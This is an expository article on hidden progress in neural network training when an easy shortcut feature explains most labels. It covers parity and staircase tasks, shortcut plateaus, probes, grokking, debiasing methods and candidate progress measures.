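# Hidden progress on hard features while a shortcut explains the data

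## Easy features, hard features and how training finds them

Hidden progress is change inside a neural network during training that its performance curves do not show. Suppose a network is learning to tell photographs of trucks from photographs of cars, where 90% of the trucks have a red border and 90% of the cars have a blue one, with the colors reversed for the rest. Border color is much easier to learn than the shape of a vehicle, so the network soon reaches 90% accuracy. It stays at that level for far longer than it took to reach it, and then accuracy starts to climb again. Swapping the borders at this point no longer changes most answers, because the network has begun to classify by the vehicle.

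Training may have drifted during the flat stretch until it found the shape of a truck by luck. Or the network's ability to recognize a truck may have been growing the whole time, while the border still determined its output. If so, could someone with access to the network's weights have seen that growth early enough to predict when the change would come?

Borders also mislead classifiers trained on real photographs, but these classifiers rarely make such a clean switch to the hard feature later. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) describes a classifier that had apparently learned to expect uniformly colored edges in pictures of aeroplanes, so adding a strip of sky-blue padding slightly raised its aeroplane score. In *Complexity Matters* (2024), Qiu, Kuang and Goel joined pictures of handwritten digits to photographs of trucks and cars, with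 the digit as the easy cue, and their networks never came close to classifying perfectly by the vehicle. With artificial inputs made of +1s and −1s, their networks did complete the switch, even when the easy cue was right 99% of the time. This is why much of the evidence on hidden progress comes from artificial inputs.

### What happens in a training step

A network computes an output f(x; θ) from an input x, where θ is a long list of adjustable numbers, the weights. Gradient descent adjusts them. At each step the algorithm takes a batch of B examples, works out how the average loss would change if each weight moved a little (this list of slopes is the gradient), and moves every weight a small distance downhill. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, use an update of this form:

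$$\theta \leftarrow (1-\delta)\,\theta \;-\; \eta\,\nabla_\theta\, \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \ell\big(y_i, f(x_i;\theta)\big)$$

Here η is the learning rate, δ is the weight decay and ℓ is the loss, a number that is large when the output for example i is far from its correct label y_i. A common choice is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Accuracy only counts right answers, so a network that gives the correct label a probability of 51% is as accurate as one that gives it 99%, though their losses are about 0.67 and 0.01. Accuracy can therefore stay flat while the loss falls, and a plateau is puzzling only when the loss is flat too.

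The population gradient is the slope averaged over every example the data source could produce, weighted by how often each occurs. A batch gives only a noisy estimate of it. Over thousands of steps the noise largely cancels, while a small component that always points in the same direction adds up.

Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, so a weight fades toward zero unless gradients from the loss counteract the shrinkage. The classical view treats weight decay as a penalty that favors small weights and simple functions. In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) argue that it never helps modern networks in that role, and instead helps by changing the course of training. In *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026) found, for example, that it slows the rise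 in sharpness, which is how steeply the loss curves around the current weights. A late switch away from an easy cue does not require weight decay, since Qiu and colleagues used none by default in their runs on ±1 inputs.

Training can use new examples in every batch or go through one fixed set repeatedly. With new batches, the network cannot rely on memorizing, and the training loss is an unbiased estimate of the loss on unseen data. With a fixed set, the two losses can diverge. *The Deep Bootstrap Framework* (Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi, 2020) measured the effect by training the same image classifiers on 50,000 pictures shown 100 times each and on 5 million pictures shown once each (synthetic ones, since the original collection was far too small). Errors on unseen pictures were close, often within 3% across 500 randomly drawn architectures. However, the comparison stopped once the network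 trained on the fixed set made errors on only 1% of it. After that point, that network has almost nothing left to correct, while one trained on new data keeps improving.

### Shortcuts, counterexamples and balanced tests

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder test conditions. A slightly narrower meaning is more useful for following a network through training. A *shortcut* is an easy feature that agrees with the correct label on most training examples but does not determine it. The *hard feature* determines the label and takes longer to learn. In the opening example, the border is the shortcut and the vehicle is the hard feature. Many papers use the terms "spurious" and "core" instead. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022), for example, treats fur as a core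 cue for an otter because it is part of the animal.

The *correlation strength*, λ, is the share of training examples on which the shortcut and the hard feature agree, here 0.9. In a set of 10,000 pictures, the other 1,000 are *counterexamples*, which are trucks with blue borders and cars with red ones. At λ = 0.5, the shortcut predicts the label no better than chance. At λ = 1, there are no counterexamples, so the vehicle and the border fit the labels equally well.

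A *balanced test* is one on which the shortcut is right exactly half the time. A network that uses only the border scores 90% on data like its training set, 50% on a balanced test and 0% on the counterexamples, so the balanced score is the one to watch to see when the vehicle starts to affect the network's answers. *Learning Not to Learn* (2018) used a ten-class version in which each digit had a characteristic color in the training set, but test digits were colored at random, so color gave the right answer on about one test digit in ten.

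*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reports that a network trained on colored digits learns color much sooner than shape. One method for correcting this bias relies on that order. It trains one network to be biased and gives extra weight to the examples that network gets wrong. The method fails when color is the task and shape is the bias. "Easy" and "hard" therefore describe how quickly training finds a feature, regardless of which feature a person wants the network to learn.

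*Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) proves, for a simplified model of such data, that after a certain number of steps the network has learned the shortcut while its weights along the hard feature are still close to their starting size. Its test accuracy then equals the share of examples on which the two features agree. This doesn't rule out hidden progress on the hard feature, because tiny weights can still be growing, and the theorem covers only the early phase of training, while a plateau can continue long after that.

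Training finds some features before others, but the reason is less settled. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for the study of training dynamics, reviews evidence that networks learn differences between class averages first, then covariances, and only later more complex statistics. Language models start with the frequencies of single words and word pairs. The same paper allows that networks may instead prefer patterns that occur often, and that simple patterns merely happen to be common. Networks with very small initial weights also show long plateaus and sharp drops in loss as they learn increasingly complex functions, a pattern that *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes as proved only in certain restricted settings. Simplicity and frequency are hard to separate in photographs, so it helps to have a feature whose difficulty the experimenter can set.

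### Parity

Parity is such a feature. The inputs are all +1 or −1, and the label is the product of a chosen few. Take 50 inputs and let the label be

$$y = x_1 x_2 x_3 x_4 .$$

If these four are +1, −1, +1, +1, the label is −1. Flipping any one of them changes the label to +1. The other 46 inputs don't affect the label, but the learner is not given this information.

A learner that has found three of the four inputs might predict x₁x₂x₃. The prediction times the label then equals x₄, because each of the three shared inputs appears twice and (±1)² = 1. So the prediction is right when x₄ = +1, which is half the time.

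| Inputs in the guess | Guess × label | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₂x₃x₄ | 50% |
| 1, 2 | x₃x₄ | 50% |
| 1, 2, 3 | x₄ | 50% |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 100% |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | x₅ | 50% |

Only one of the 230,300 ways to choose four inputs out of 50 gives better accuracy than chance, so a choice that includes three of the four correct inputs scores no higher than one that includes none.

A random example contradicts any given wrong choice of inputs with probability one half, so after 30 examples the right choice is almost surely the only one left. The difficulty is the computation needed to find it. Barak and colleagues cite a lower bound for learners that work from noisy averages over the data, as gradient training does. With n inputs of which k are relevant, these learners need on the order of n^k queries. Lengthening the parity makes the feature harder, which gives a control over difficulty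 that photographs lack. Qiu and colleagues used a short parity as the shortcut and a longer one as the hard feature.

Ordinary networks learn small parities, but only after a long period of performing no better than chance. Barak and colleagues concluded that the networks make steady but hidden progress during that period.

### Fourier coefficients

Write χ_S(x) for the parity of the inputs in a set S. For a function f on n inputs of ±1, the Fourier coefficient at S is

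$$\hat f(S) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,f(x)\,\chi_S(x)\,],$$

the average of the product when all 2ⁿ inputs are equally likely. As *A Brief Introduction to Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Cube* (2008) explains, this measures the correlation between f and that parity. If f also takes only the values ±1, a coefficient of c means that the two agree on a share (1 + c)/2 of inputs: 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance and −1 is perfect disagreement.

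The majority of three inputs, an example from O'Donnell, in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, is small enough to check by hand. Majority agrees with x₁ on six of the eight possible inputs, or 75%, which makes the coefficient ½. The same holds for x₂ and x₃. It agrees with the product x₁x₂x₃ on only two of the eight, when all three inputs are alike, so that coefficient is −½. All the others are zero, and the function is the sum of its parts:

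$$\mathrm{Maj}(x) = \tfrac12(x_1+x_2+x_3) - \tfrac12\,x_1x_2x_3 .$$

A learner that detects x₁ has already made some progress. But the four-bit parity has a coefficient of 1 at its own set and 0 at every other set, including the smaller sets inside its own, as the table above shows. The label is therefore uncorrelated with any group of inputs except the exact right one.

Shortcuts can be measured on the same scale. The border has a correlation of 2λ − 1 = 0.8 with the label on training data with λ = 0.9, and no correlation on a balanced test set.

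### Grokking

Long plateaus became a popular subject with *grokking*, in which a network performs well on new data only long after it has fitted its training data. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named it in *Grokking*, where they trained small transformers to fill in tables of arithmetic with each number replaced by a meaningless symbol. One table held every division modulo 97 (9,312 equations, half of them for training). Accuracy on the training half was nearly perfect in under 1,000 steps, but accuracy on the other half hardly moved before step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to catch up. That run had no weight decay, though on another table, of products of permutations, weight decay more than halved the data needed compared with most other interventions. When about a quarter of that second table was available for training, removing one more percentage point of the table lengthened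 the median time to generalize by 40 to 50%. The training set has to be fixed in these experiments, because fresh samples would soon cover the whole table. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, later induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in models as simple as linear regression. According to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, grokking still appears almost exclusively in closed domains. Unlike a grokking network, which fits its training set long before it generalizes, the truck classifier is visibly stuck at 90% accuracy on its training data.

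### Readouts and probes

The last layer of a classifier, called the *readout*, usually computes each output score as a weighted sum of the nodes in the layer before it. *Spuriosity Rankings* describes each of those nodes as a feature. A feature can be present in the network without affecting its output. If the readout gives a truck-detecting node a weight near zero, the node may respond to every truck in the data set, but the accuracy curve will look just as it would without that node.

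A researcher can use a *probe* to look for such a node, or for a combination of nodes that does the same job. The researcher records the unmodified network's internal activations h on labeled examples and fits a simple classifier to them, typically of the form g(Wh + b). High accuracy means that the feature can be decoded from the activations, but Barez and colleagues stress that the network may still not use it. Later layers may not use the information, and a flexible enough probe can compute a property that the network never represented. They recommend simple probes, along with a control probe fitted to random labels to show how much the probe can achieve on its own.

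A shortcut can make a probe's accuracy misleading. A probe for "truck" fitted to the original training pictures could reach 90% by decoding the border. Qiu and colleagues avoided this by using balanced data. At the end of each training pass, they used logistic regression to fit a new last layer to the network's activations on up to 2,000 balanced examples, then scored it on up to 2,000 others. If the new layer classifies the vehicle correctly while the network's own answers still follow the border, the network already encodes the hard feature, but its original last layer gives that feature too little weight to decide the answer.

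## When a shortcut accounts for a flat training curve

A network's accuracy can stay at 90% for a long time because the network relies on a shortcut or because a tenth of its training labels are wrong. Knowing in advance what the network would score using only the shortcut helps tell these cases apart. Qiu and colleagues designed a data set that lets us calculate this score.

### A data set with a known shortcut

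Each input is a string of +1s and −1s. The hard feature f_c depends on one group of positions, x_c, and the shortcut f_s depends on a separate group, x_s. The remaining positions are noise. The label is always f_c(x_c). In one version, f_s is the parity of four positions and f_c is the parity of ten others.

Each example at correlation strength λ comes from a two-step draw. With probability λ, pick at random among all the strings on which f_s and f_c agree. Otherwise, pick among those on which they disagree:

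$$\mathcal D_\lambda=\lambda\,\mathcal D_{\text{same}}+(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal D_{\text{diff}} .$$

If f_s is +1 on exactly half of all strings, the same data can also be made by drawing a share 2(1 − λ) of the strings completely at random and the rest from strings on which the two features agree. At λ = 0.9, 20% of the strings are random, and half of those are counterexamples. Setting λ = 0.5 gives the balanced test set.

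### The best predictor that sees only the shortcut

Suppose a predictor sees x_s and nothing else. All it can learn about the label is that f_s gives the right answer with probability λ. Let h be its output and σ(h) = 1/(1 + e^(−h)) the probability it assigns to the label +1. If u = f_s·h, then σ(u) is the probability it assigns to the shortcut's answer, and the average cross-entropy loss is

$$L(u)=-\lambda\log\sigma(u)-(1-\lambda)\log\sigma(-u).$$

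The slope of L is σ(u) − λ, so the loss is lowest where σ(u) = λ. Solving for h gives

$$h^*(x)=\log\!\Big(\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\Big)\,f_s(x_s).$$

At λ = 0.9, the output favors the shortcut's answer by log 9 ≈ 2.2, which corresponds to 90% confidence. The loss is 0.105 on examples where the shortcut is right and 2.303 on counterexamples, for an average of 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 ≈ 0.325 nats (the unit of cross-entropy with natural logarithms).

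Gradient descent is not guaranteed to reach this optimum, but there is some reason to expect it to. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that an idealized single neuron's output on the shortcut settles at exactly this log-odds value if the hard feature is absent.

A *shortcut plateau* at λ = 0.9 is therefore a stretch of training in which four numbers stay close to these values:

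- training accuracy of 90%
- a loss of 0.325
- balanced accuracy of 50%
- accuracy of 0% on the counterexamples

Training accuracy and loss are not enough to identify the plateau. If someone flipped a random tenth of the labels, a network that had fully learned the hard feature would also score 90% with a loss of 0.325, but it would make mistakes at the same rate on counterexamples and other examples. Balanced accuracy of 50% is ambiguous too, because random guessing gives the same score. However, random guessing gets half of the counterexamples right, while the shortcut gets none of them right.

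The loss can reveal changes that the accuracies miss. A network that follows the shortcut with 99% confidence has the same three accuracies but a loss of 0.47, which will fall as its confidence drops toward 90%. No predictor that sees only the shortcut can get below 0.325 on new data, so a loss of 0.30 there would mean that something besides the shortcut already affects the outputs, even if accuracy had not changed.

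### What the networks did

Qiu and colleagues trained two-layer networks with 100 hidden neurons on fresh batches of 64 examples. They tracked the correlation between the network's answers and each feature over random strings. For the hard feature, this correlation equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. On a shortcut plateau, the answers have a correlation of 1 with the shortcut and 0 with the hard feature.

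With parities of degree 4 and 10 (the number of inputs in each product) and λ = 0.9, the network came to agree completely with the shortcut, so it was wrong on exactly the counterexamples. Later, its correlation with the hard feature rose and its correlation with the shortcut fell. This is partly because the two features agree on only half of random strings, so the two correlations cannot add up to more than 1, and the correlation with the shortcut must fall as the other approaches 1. The fall does not mean that the network has lost the shortcut, which a probe could still recover.

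They also counted the epochs until the correlation with the hard feature reached 0.95, equivalent to 97.5% balanced accuracy. The number of epochs hardly changed for λ up to about 0.8, then rose markedly. Easier shortcuts delayed the hard feature more, but even a shortcut almost as complex as the hard feature caused some delay. When the shortcut was both complex and strongly correlated with the label, results varied widely across repeated parity runs.

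Training on pictures that join a digit to a truck or a car had a similar first stage. With 0 and 1 as the digits and λ = 0.9, a large image network (ResNet-50) came to follow the digit completely. The second stage was weaker, and the correlation with the vehicle stayed well below 0.9 in tests of different shortcuts on these pictures. The paper notes that such data are noisy and that only 10,000 truck and car pictures were available.

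On Waterbirds, a collection of pictures of birds against land or water backgrounds, a network that started from random weights never learned the bird feature. A network can therefore fail to leave a shortcut even when the data contain counterexamples. When training started from a network already trained on other photographs, the correlation with the shortcut stayed low throughout.

### Other flat stretches

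Training curves also go flat for reasons unrelated to a shortcut. The table compares the shortcut plateau at λ = 0.9 with three other cases for a binary label.

| Why the curve is flat | Training accuracy | Training loss | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy on new counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut in use | 90% | 0.325 | 50% | 0% |
| No usable signal yet | 50% | 0.693 | 50% | 50% |
| Training data memorized, new inputs judged by the shortcut | 100% | near 0 | 50% | 0% |
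| Part of the output solved | depends on the part | depends on the part | same as in training | same as on other examples |

Parity with no shortcut in the data is the standard example of a task where a network has no usable signal at first. Barak and colleagues proved for an idealized network, trained in infinitely small steps, that the error stays at 49% or more for nearly all of the time before the network solves the task. The plateau depends on the architecture, though. In wide two-layer networks with polynomial activations, they saw the error fall steadily from the start. If the shortcut is itself a parity, accuracy should plateau twice, first at 50% until the network finds the shortcut and then at 90%.

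A network that has memorized its training data is easy to recognize, because its training accuracy is 100%. Grokking starts from such a state.

Partial solutions occur when the output has several parts, such as a sequence of symbols, and the loss stays at the level set by the unsolved parts. Sorting the errors by position in the output helps distinguish this case from a shortcut plateau, where the errors fall on particular inputs instead. Transformers also have long loss plateaus that *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) attributes largely to the time they take to learn where to direct attention.

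### When the correlation is perfect or weak

At λ = 1, the formula for the best shortcut-only predictor gives an infinite output, and the lowest possible loss is zero. Without counterexamples, the network can keep lowering its loss by growing more confident in the shortcut. It would score 50% on a balanced test, but no training example could correct it. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) argues that training data often contain too little information to distinguish a spurious relationship from the intended one. It also shows that training runs that differ only in random seed can produce predictors that rely on different shortcuts.

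A few counterexamples may not help much within a normal training run. LaBonte and Muthukumar study data in which the label is the negative product of two inputs and the shortcut is a third input. (Their λ is the share of counterexamples, the reverse of the convention here.) They prove that if this share shrinks faster than 1/log d as the number of inputs d grows, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the counterexamples after roughly as many examples as a network needs to learn the product without the shortcut. The theorem does not cover longer training. In simulations with 100 inputs and a large enough share of counterexamples, several neurons began to learn the product around step 500.

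A weak shortcut produces a plateau that is hard to tell from random guessing. At λ = 0.6 the network would stay at 60% accuracy with a loss of 0.673, only 0.02 below the loss from guessing. At λ = 0.55 the gap in loss is 0.005. The accuracy of a network that guesses varies by about six percentage points from one batch of 64 to the next, so a single batch is not enough to tell 55% from 50%. Accuracy on the counterexamples still separates the two cases, because it is 0% for a network that follows the shortcut and 50% for one that guesses, whatever λ is.

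The network is also less certain to learn a weak shortcut first. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that shortcuts had more influence on a trained network when they correlated more strongly with the label. In one experiment, the network learned a second, harder shortcut more slowly than the true label. A feature like that agrees with most labels but produces no plateau, and it is not a shortcut under the definition used here.

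### When the network memorizes the counterexamples

A network trained on a small, fixed data set can also correct its mistakes by memorizing the counterexamples one by one. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) isolated this effect in a simple model. Each input had a hard feature, a shortcut five times as large that agreed with the label 90% of the time, and a set of random numbers unique to that example. Without the random numbers, the network first followed the shortcut and then moved to the hard feature. When they were included, the network used them to fit the counterexamples, and training loss went to zero even though the network continued to classify new inputs by the shortcut.

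Once this happens, the shortcut plateau is over by the definition above, since training accuracy is no longer 90%. But accuracy on held-out data from the same source would still be 90%, because the model still uses the shortcut on every new case. Anyone who watches only the training curve could mistake memorization for learning the hard feature.

Qiu and colleagues saw a similar outcome when they trained on 20,000 fixed parity examples. Many runs ended with a low correlation with the hard feature, and the result depended heavily on the random starting weights.

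Real photographs show the same pattern in a milder form. CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits used to train hair-color classifiers, and blond men make up 1% of its training pictures. *FairDropout* (2025) reports a large gap between training and test accuracy on the worst-off group. In a comparison by Bayat and colleagues, ordinary training reached 95.6% accuracy on CelebA overall and 47.2% on the worst-off group, so the model relied heavily on the shortcut but not for every answer. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) locates the memorization in a small share of neurons. Interfering with those neurons substantially lowered training accuracy on minority examples and barely affected the majority.

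### Staircase functions

The definition fails altogether on data where the network learns both features at the same time. Qiu and colleagues produced this case with staircase functions. A staircase of degree d adds up products of increasing length and takes the sign of the total (counting zero as positive):

$$\mathrm{sc}_d(x)=\operatorname{sign}\big(x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3+\dots+x_1x_2\cdots x_d\big).$$

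For d = 3 and the inputs +1, −1, +1, the terms are +1, −1 and −1, so the answer is −1. On random strings the terms behave like independent coin flips and the staircase is their majority vote, so each term alone has some correlation with the answer. In a staircase of degree 7, the first input agrees with the answer on about 66% of strings. In a parity, a group that leaves out any of the relevant inputs can't predict the answer on more than 50% of strings.

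In one experiment, the shortcut was a staircase of degree 7 and the hard feature was a staircase of degree 14, again with λ = 0.9. The paper gives a formula for the correlation of any product of inputs with the label. This correlation is 0.25 for the first input of the shortcut and 0.21 for the first input of the hard feature, so a network that starts on the shortcut has an almost equally strong signal for the hard feature. With parities, the label correlates only with the two complete products, and the network learns the short one much sooner.

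The trained networks behaved as expected from these numbers. They learned both staircases at the same time, from the short products to the long ones, and repeated runs were very similar. No network followed the shortcut completely before it had begun to learn the hard feature. A network's training accuracy may well pass through 90%, but at that point it gets some counterexamples right and some ordinary examples wrong.

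(The even degree of the hard feature is a small flaw in the set-up. Ties count as positive, so about 60% of random strings have the label +1, and the best loss from the shortcut alone shifts from 0.325 to about 0.317.)

### Debiasing methods that depend on a plateau

Several methods for removing a shortcut rely on a clean plateau. Just Train Twice, which resembles the earlier method for colored digits, stops training a first network early, then trains a second one with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. During a shortcut plateau, those examples are exactly the counterexamples to the shortcut, so the extra weight goes to the right ones. The method doesn't need shortcut labels in its training data, but its users normally choose the stopping time and other settings with a validation set that has them.

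Qiu and colleagues tested how well such methods find the counterexamples. One of their scores is the number of counterexamples the method picks, divided by the number of examples that are counterexamples, picked by the method, or both. If there are 6,000 counterexamples and the method picks all of them along with 6,000 ordinary examples, the score is 0.5. The score came close to 1 on parities when they stopped at the right time, but it never passed 0.5 on staircases, whichever epoch they stopped at.

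The second round of training then lowered balanced accuracy. On the staircase data, accuracy was 78% after ordinary training, 64% after Just Train Twice, and about 58% after SPARE, a method from *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang, Gan and colleagues, 2024). Picking the examples with the highest loss brought it down to about 35%, worse than guessing. Training on balanced data from the start gave 88%, so the hard feature was learnable. Accuracy fell in the same order on a harder picture task, where cats and dogs were the hard feature and trucks and cars were the shortcut. It was 69% before debiasing, about 58% after Just Train Twice, and 51% after SPARE.

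Yang and colleagues proved that a network's early outputs separate examples with the spurious feature from the rest. The staircase result shows that this separation depends on the shortcut being much easier than the hard feature, which is consistent with the theorem. The two staircases in this test had degrees 10 and 14, closer in difficulty than the 7 and 14 used in earlier runs, and the network saw the same 60,000 examples repeatedly. Those choices may explain some of the failure to separate the examples.

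Even where a plateau exists, training can stop too early or too late. LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that if it stops before the network has learned the shortcut, the network's mistakes may have little to do with the counterexamples. If it stops after the hard feature has begun to affect the answers, the network already gets some counterexamples right. Someone who does not know the shortcut cannot check for either problem, because they cannot measure λ or accuracy on the counterexamples. Qiu and colleagues found that the methods identified counterexamples poorly on every real data set they tried, including CelebA and two collections of text, which suggests that clean shortcut plateaus are uncommon outside constructed data.

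## What counts as hidden progress

During a shortcut plateau, loss and accuracy look the same whether or not the network is learning the hard feature. To tell the difference, researchers look for a *progress measure*, a number computed from the network's internal state that changes before the network's behavior does. Many internal numbers change during training, but most have little to do with the hard feature. The two papers that shaped the subject set different conditions for counting a number as a progress measure.

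### Two definitions

Barak and colleagues count any function of the training state as a progress measure if it helps predict how much longer a network that has not yet succeeded will take to do so. The training state is the weights plus whatever else the optimizer carries from one step to the next, such as momentum.

Almost every learning procedure has a progress measure in this sense. The exceptions are memoryless procedures, whose expected wait never changes. Suppose someone looks for a four-input parity among 50 inputs by drawing one of the 230,300 candidates at random, testing it and putting it back. The expected wait is 230,300 draws at the start and the same after 100,000 failures. If they instead go through the candidates in a fixed order, the expected wait is about 115,000 tries at the start and about 65,000 after 100,000 failures, so the number of tries so far is a progress measure.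 Barak and colleagues give this kind of search as an example of a trivial progress measure. They mainly wanted to rule out memoryless search, which a weak definition is enough to do.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, look for a metric that changes before behavior does, is causally linked to the change in behavior and varies more smoothly. They trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 113, a task on which these networks grok. They analyzed a trained network and found that it turns numbers into rotations and adds the angles, using only five of 56 possible frequencies. They then measured how much those five frequencies contributed to the outputs at earlier checkpoints. The contribution began to grow thousands of epochs before test loss fell. However, they write that they have no general way to use such measures to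 predict when the shift will happen.

A measure can meet one definition without meeting the other. A score computed once from the starting weights might separate fast runs from slow ones, which is enough for Barak and colleagues, but it fails Nanda and colleagues' definition because it never changes during training. A mechanism might grow smoothly and cause the eventual shift, as Nanda and colleagues require, but fail Barak and colleagues' definition because the shift can come anywhere from a hundred to a million steps after the mechanism is complete.

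Barez and colleagues define a progress measure as a number that varies continuously as a mechanism forms inside the network. This is closer to the second definition. They add that researchers usually derive the measure from the finished mechanism and then apply it to earlier checkpoints. This makes it useful for explaining a finished run, but much less useful for monitoring one in progress.

### Five tests

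The definitions, together with that practical problem, suggest five tests for a proposed measure.

**Lead.** The measure has to move before the behavioral shift, so both events need a date. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) dates the start of a breakthrough in a curve f to the step t that maximizes

$$[f(t+\Delta)-f(t)]-[f(t)-f(t-\Delta)],$$

which is where the slope increases most over a window of Δ steps. Applying the same rule to the measure and to balanced accuracy would give two dates to compare. The dates depend on Δ, so a lead shorter than the window means little.

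**Specificity.** The measure should respond to the hard feature, and not to the shortcut or to training in general. Loss on the counterexamples fails this test because it also falls when the network becomes less confident in the shortcut. If a network on the shortcut plateau at λ = 0.9 drops from 90% to 88% confidence, its loss on counterexamples falls from 2.30 to 2.12 and its average loss over all examples rises by only 0.002, even though it has learned nothing about the hard feature.

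**Causal role.** Nanda and colleagues removed the five key frequencies from their network's outputs, and performance fell to chance. Removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it. Barez and colleagues point out that removing a part from a finished network shows only that the network depends on it at that moment. Changing how the part forms gives stronger evidence. They describe an experiment in which Olsson and colleagues changed a transformer's architecture to make induction heads easier to form. These heads find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. With the change, one-layer models learned to use earlier text in a way they otherwise never did, and deeper models learned it sooner.

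**Timing.** Among runs at the same step, those with higher values of the measure should finish sooner. The definition by Barak and colleagues allows information that comes from elapsed time alone, and comparing runs at the same step removes it.

Ideally, a measure of hidden progress wouldn't require knowing the solution, but some do. Nobody could compute the contribution of the five frequencies before knowing which five the network would end up using. Similarly, for parity, measuring the weights on the relevant inputs requires knowing which inputs are relevant. The person who designed the task has this kind of knowledge. For example, *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) can separate the rule's share of the output directly, because the rule is a checkerboard on a 48 × 48 grid. Someone with an unfamiliar data set and a flat curve has no known rule to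 start from.

### Measures that pass only some tests

The number of training steps so far is a poor measure of hidden progress, even though it rises smoothly, starts early and needs no extra computation. Two networks at step 3,000 have the same count even if one will learn the hard feature at step 3,500 and the other at step 9,000. The count would also rise in the same way if there were no hard feature to learn.

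Total weight norm, the overall size of the network's weights, is a more serious candidate. In the modular addition runs, the sum of squared weights fell smoothly while the mechanism formed, then sharply as the network lost its memorized answers. According to a forum summary of *Omnigrok*, Liu and colleagues attribute grokking to the network starting with too large a norm and slowly moving toward the level at which it generalizes best. If that is right, the norm helps cause grokking in those experiments, and someone who knew the best level could use the norm to estimate how much time remains before the network generalizes.

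However, the norm is not specific to the hard feature. In *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir prove that, for general training losses with a small weight decay δ, the weights first settle on a set of solutions and then, at a time of order 1/δ, drift along it in a way that reduces their norm. The result does not require the labels to follow a rule, so the norm should also fall in a network that has memorized random labels. The norm can also stay nearly constant while a few important weights change a lot. If the squares of all the weights add up to 100 and the four weights that matter double from 0.1 to 0.2, the total changes by 0.12%.

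The distance of the weights from their starting values is a third case, since it grows even if the labels are pure noise. Suppose each step moves a weight by a constant drift β plus random noise of typical size σ. After t steps, the drift has moved it by βt and the noise by about σ√t. With β = 0.001 and σ = 0.05, the two are equal at step 2,500. Before then, most of the movement is noise, but by step 250,000 the drift is ten times as large. A rising curve alone doesn't show whether drift or noise moved the weights, so it has to be compared with a control run on random labels. Barak and colleagues made this comparison for parity, and the curves for real and random labels were clearly different.

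| Measure | Lead | Specific to the hard feature | Causal role | Timing | Computable without the solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step count | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Total weight norm | in some grokking runs | no | in some grokking runs | only if the best level is known | yes |
| Distance from the starting weights | yes, on parity | only against a noise control | not shown | not shown | yes |
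| Contribution of the five key frequencies | yes | yes | yes, in the finished network | not shown | no |

### The possibility of luck

A plateau might contain no progress at all. Perhaps the network wanders at random until it happens on the solution.

Millidge (2022), in *Grokking Grokking*, proposed a version of this for grokking. A network with far more weights than it needs has a connected surface of weight settings that fit the training data. Training reaches this surface at a more or less random point, where the network may generalize badly. Gradient noise then moves the network along the surface until it reaches a region that generalizes well. The follow-up *Addendum to Grokking Grokking* (2023) states the assumption that the true gradient is zero everywhere on the surface, which leaves noise as the only source of movement. Kozyrev (2024), in *How to explain grokking*, also models grokking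 as Brownian motion and compares it to the random motion behind chemical reactions.

Barak and colleagues tested the idea on parity, with new examples in every batch. If each step were an independent guess, the first success would be more likely at the first step than at any other. About 6.7% of runs, or 67,000 in a million, would succeed within a tenth of the median time. In a million trials, none did. This is strong evidence against memoryless guessing but weaker evidence against a random walk, because a walker that starts far from its target also needs time to get there.

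Their test of initialization is better evidence against a random walk. They trained networks repeatedly from the same starting weights but with different random batches. These runs finished at similar times, and most of the variation in finishing time came from the choice of starting weights. If noise had carried the network to the solution, runs from the same starting weights should have finished at widely different times.

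How training time grows with problem size is also evidence against a blind search, though weaker evidence. With 30 inputs there are about a billion possible groups, but networks learned parities of up to four inputs within 100,000 steps. Random guessing could be that fast if it were limited to groups of exactly four, since there are only 27,405 of them, but nothing in a standard ReLU network or its starting weights imposes that limit. Training time also grew faster with the number of inputs than it would for random guessing among groups of a fixed size.

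Barak and colleagues then varied the network's width from one neuron to 3 million, with 1,000 runs per setting. If the neurons were searching independently, a thousand times as many neurons should find the answer about a thousand times sooner. Instead, training times leveled off, and the main benefit of extra width was fewer very slow runs.

Width matters more when data are scarce. In *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, a paper largely by the same people, Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023) trained about 200,000 networks on fixed sets of parity examples. Wider networks succeeded more often, with less data and in fewer steps. Their explanation does involve luck. Suppose each neuron starts with nonzero weights on 10 of 50 inputs. About one neuron in 1,100 would cover all four relevant inputs, and in their theory it needs roughly 125 times fewer examples to single them out (ignoring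 constants). A wide network is more likely to contain such a neuron. But this luck is settled before training starts, and the neuron still has to learn from the gradient which of its ten inputs matter, so the result is compatible with steady hidden progress during training.

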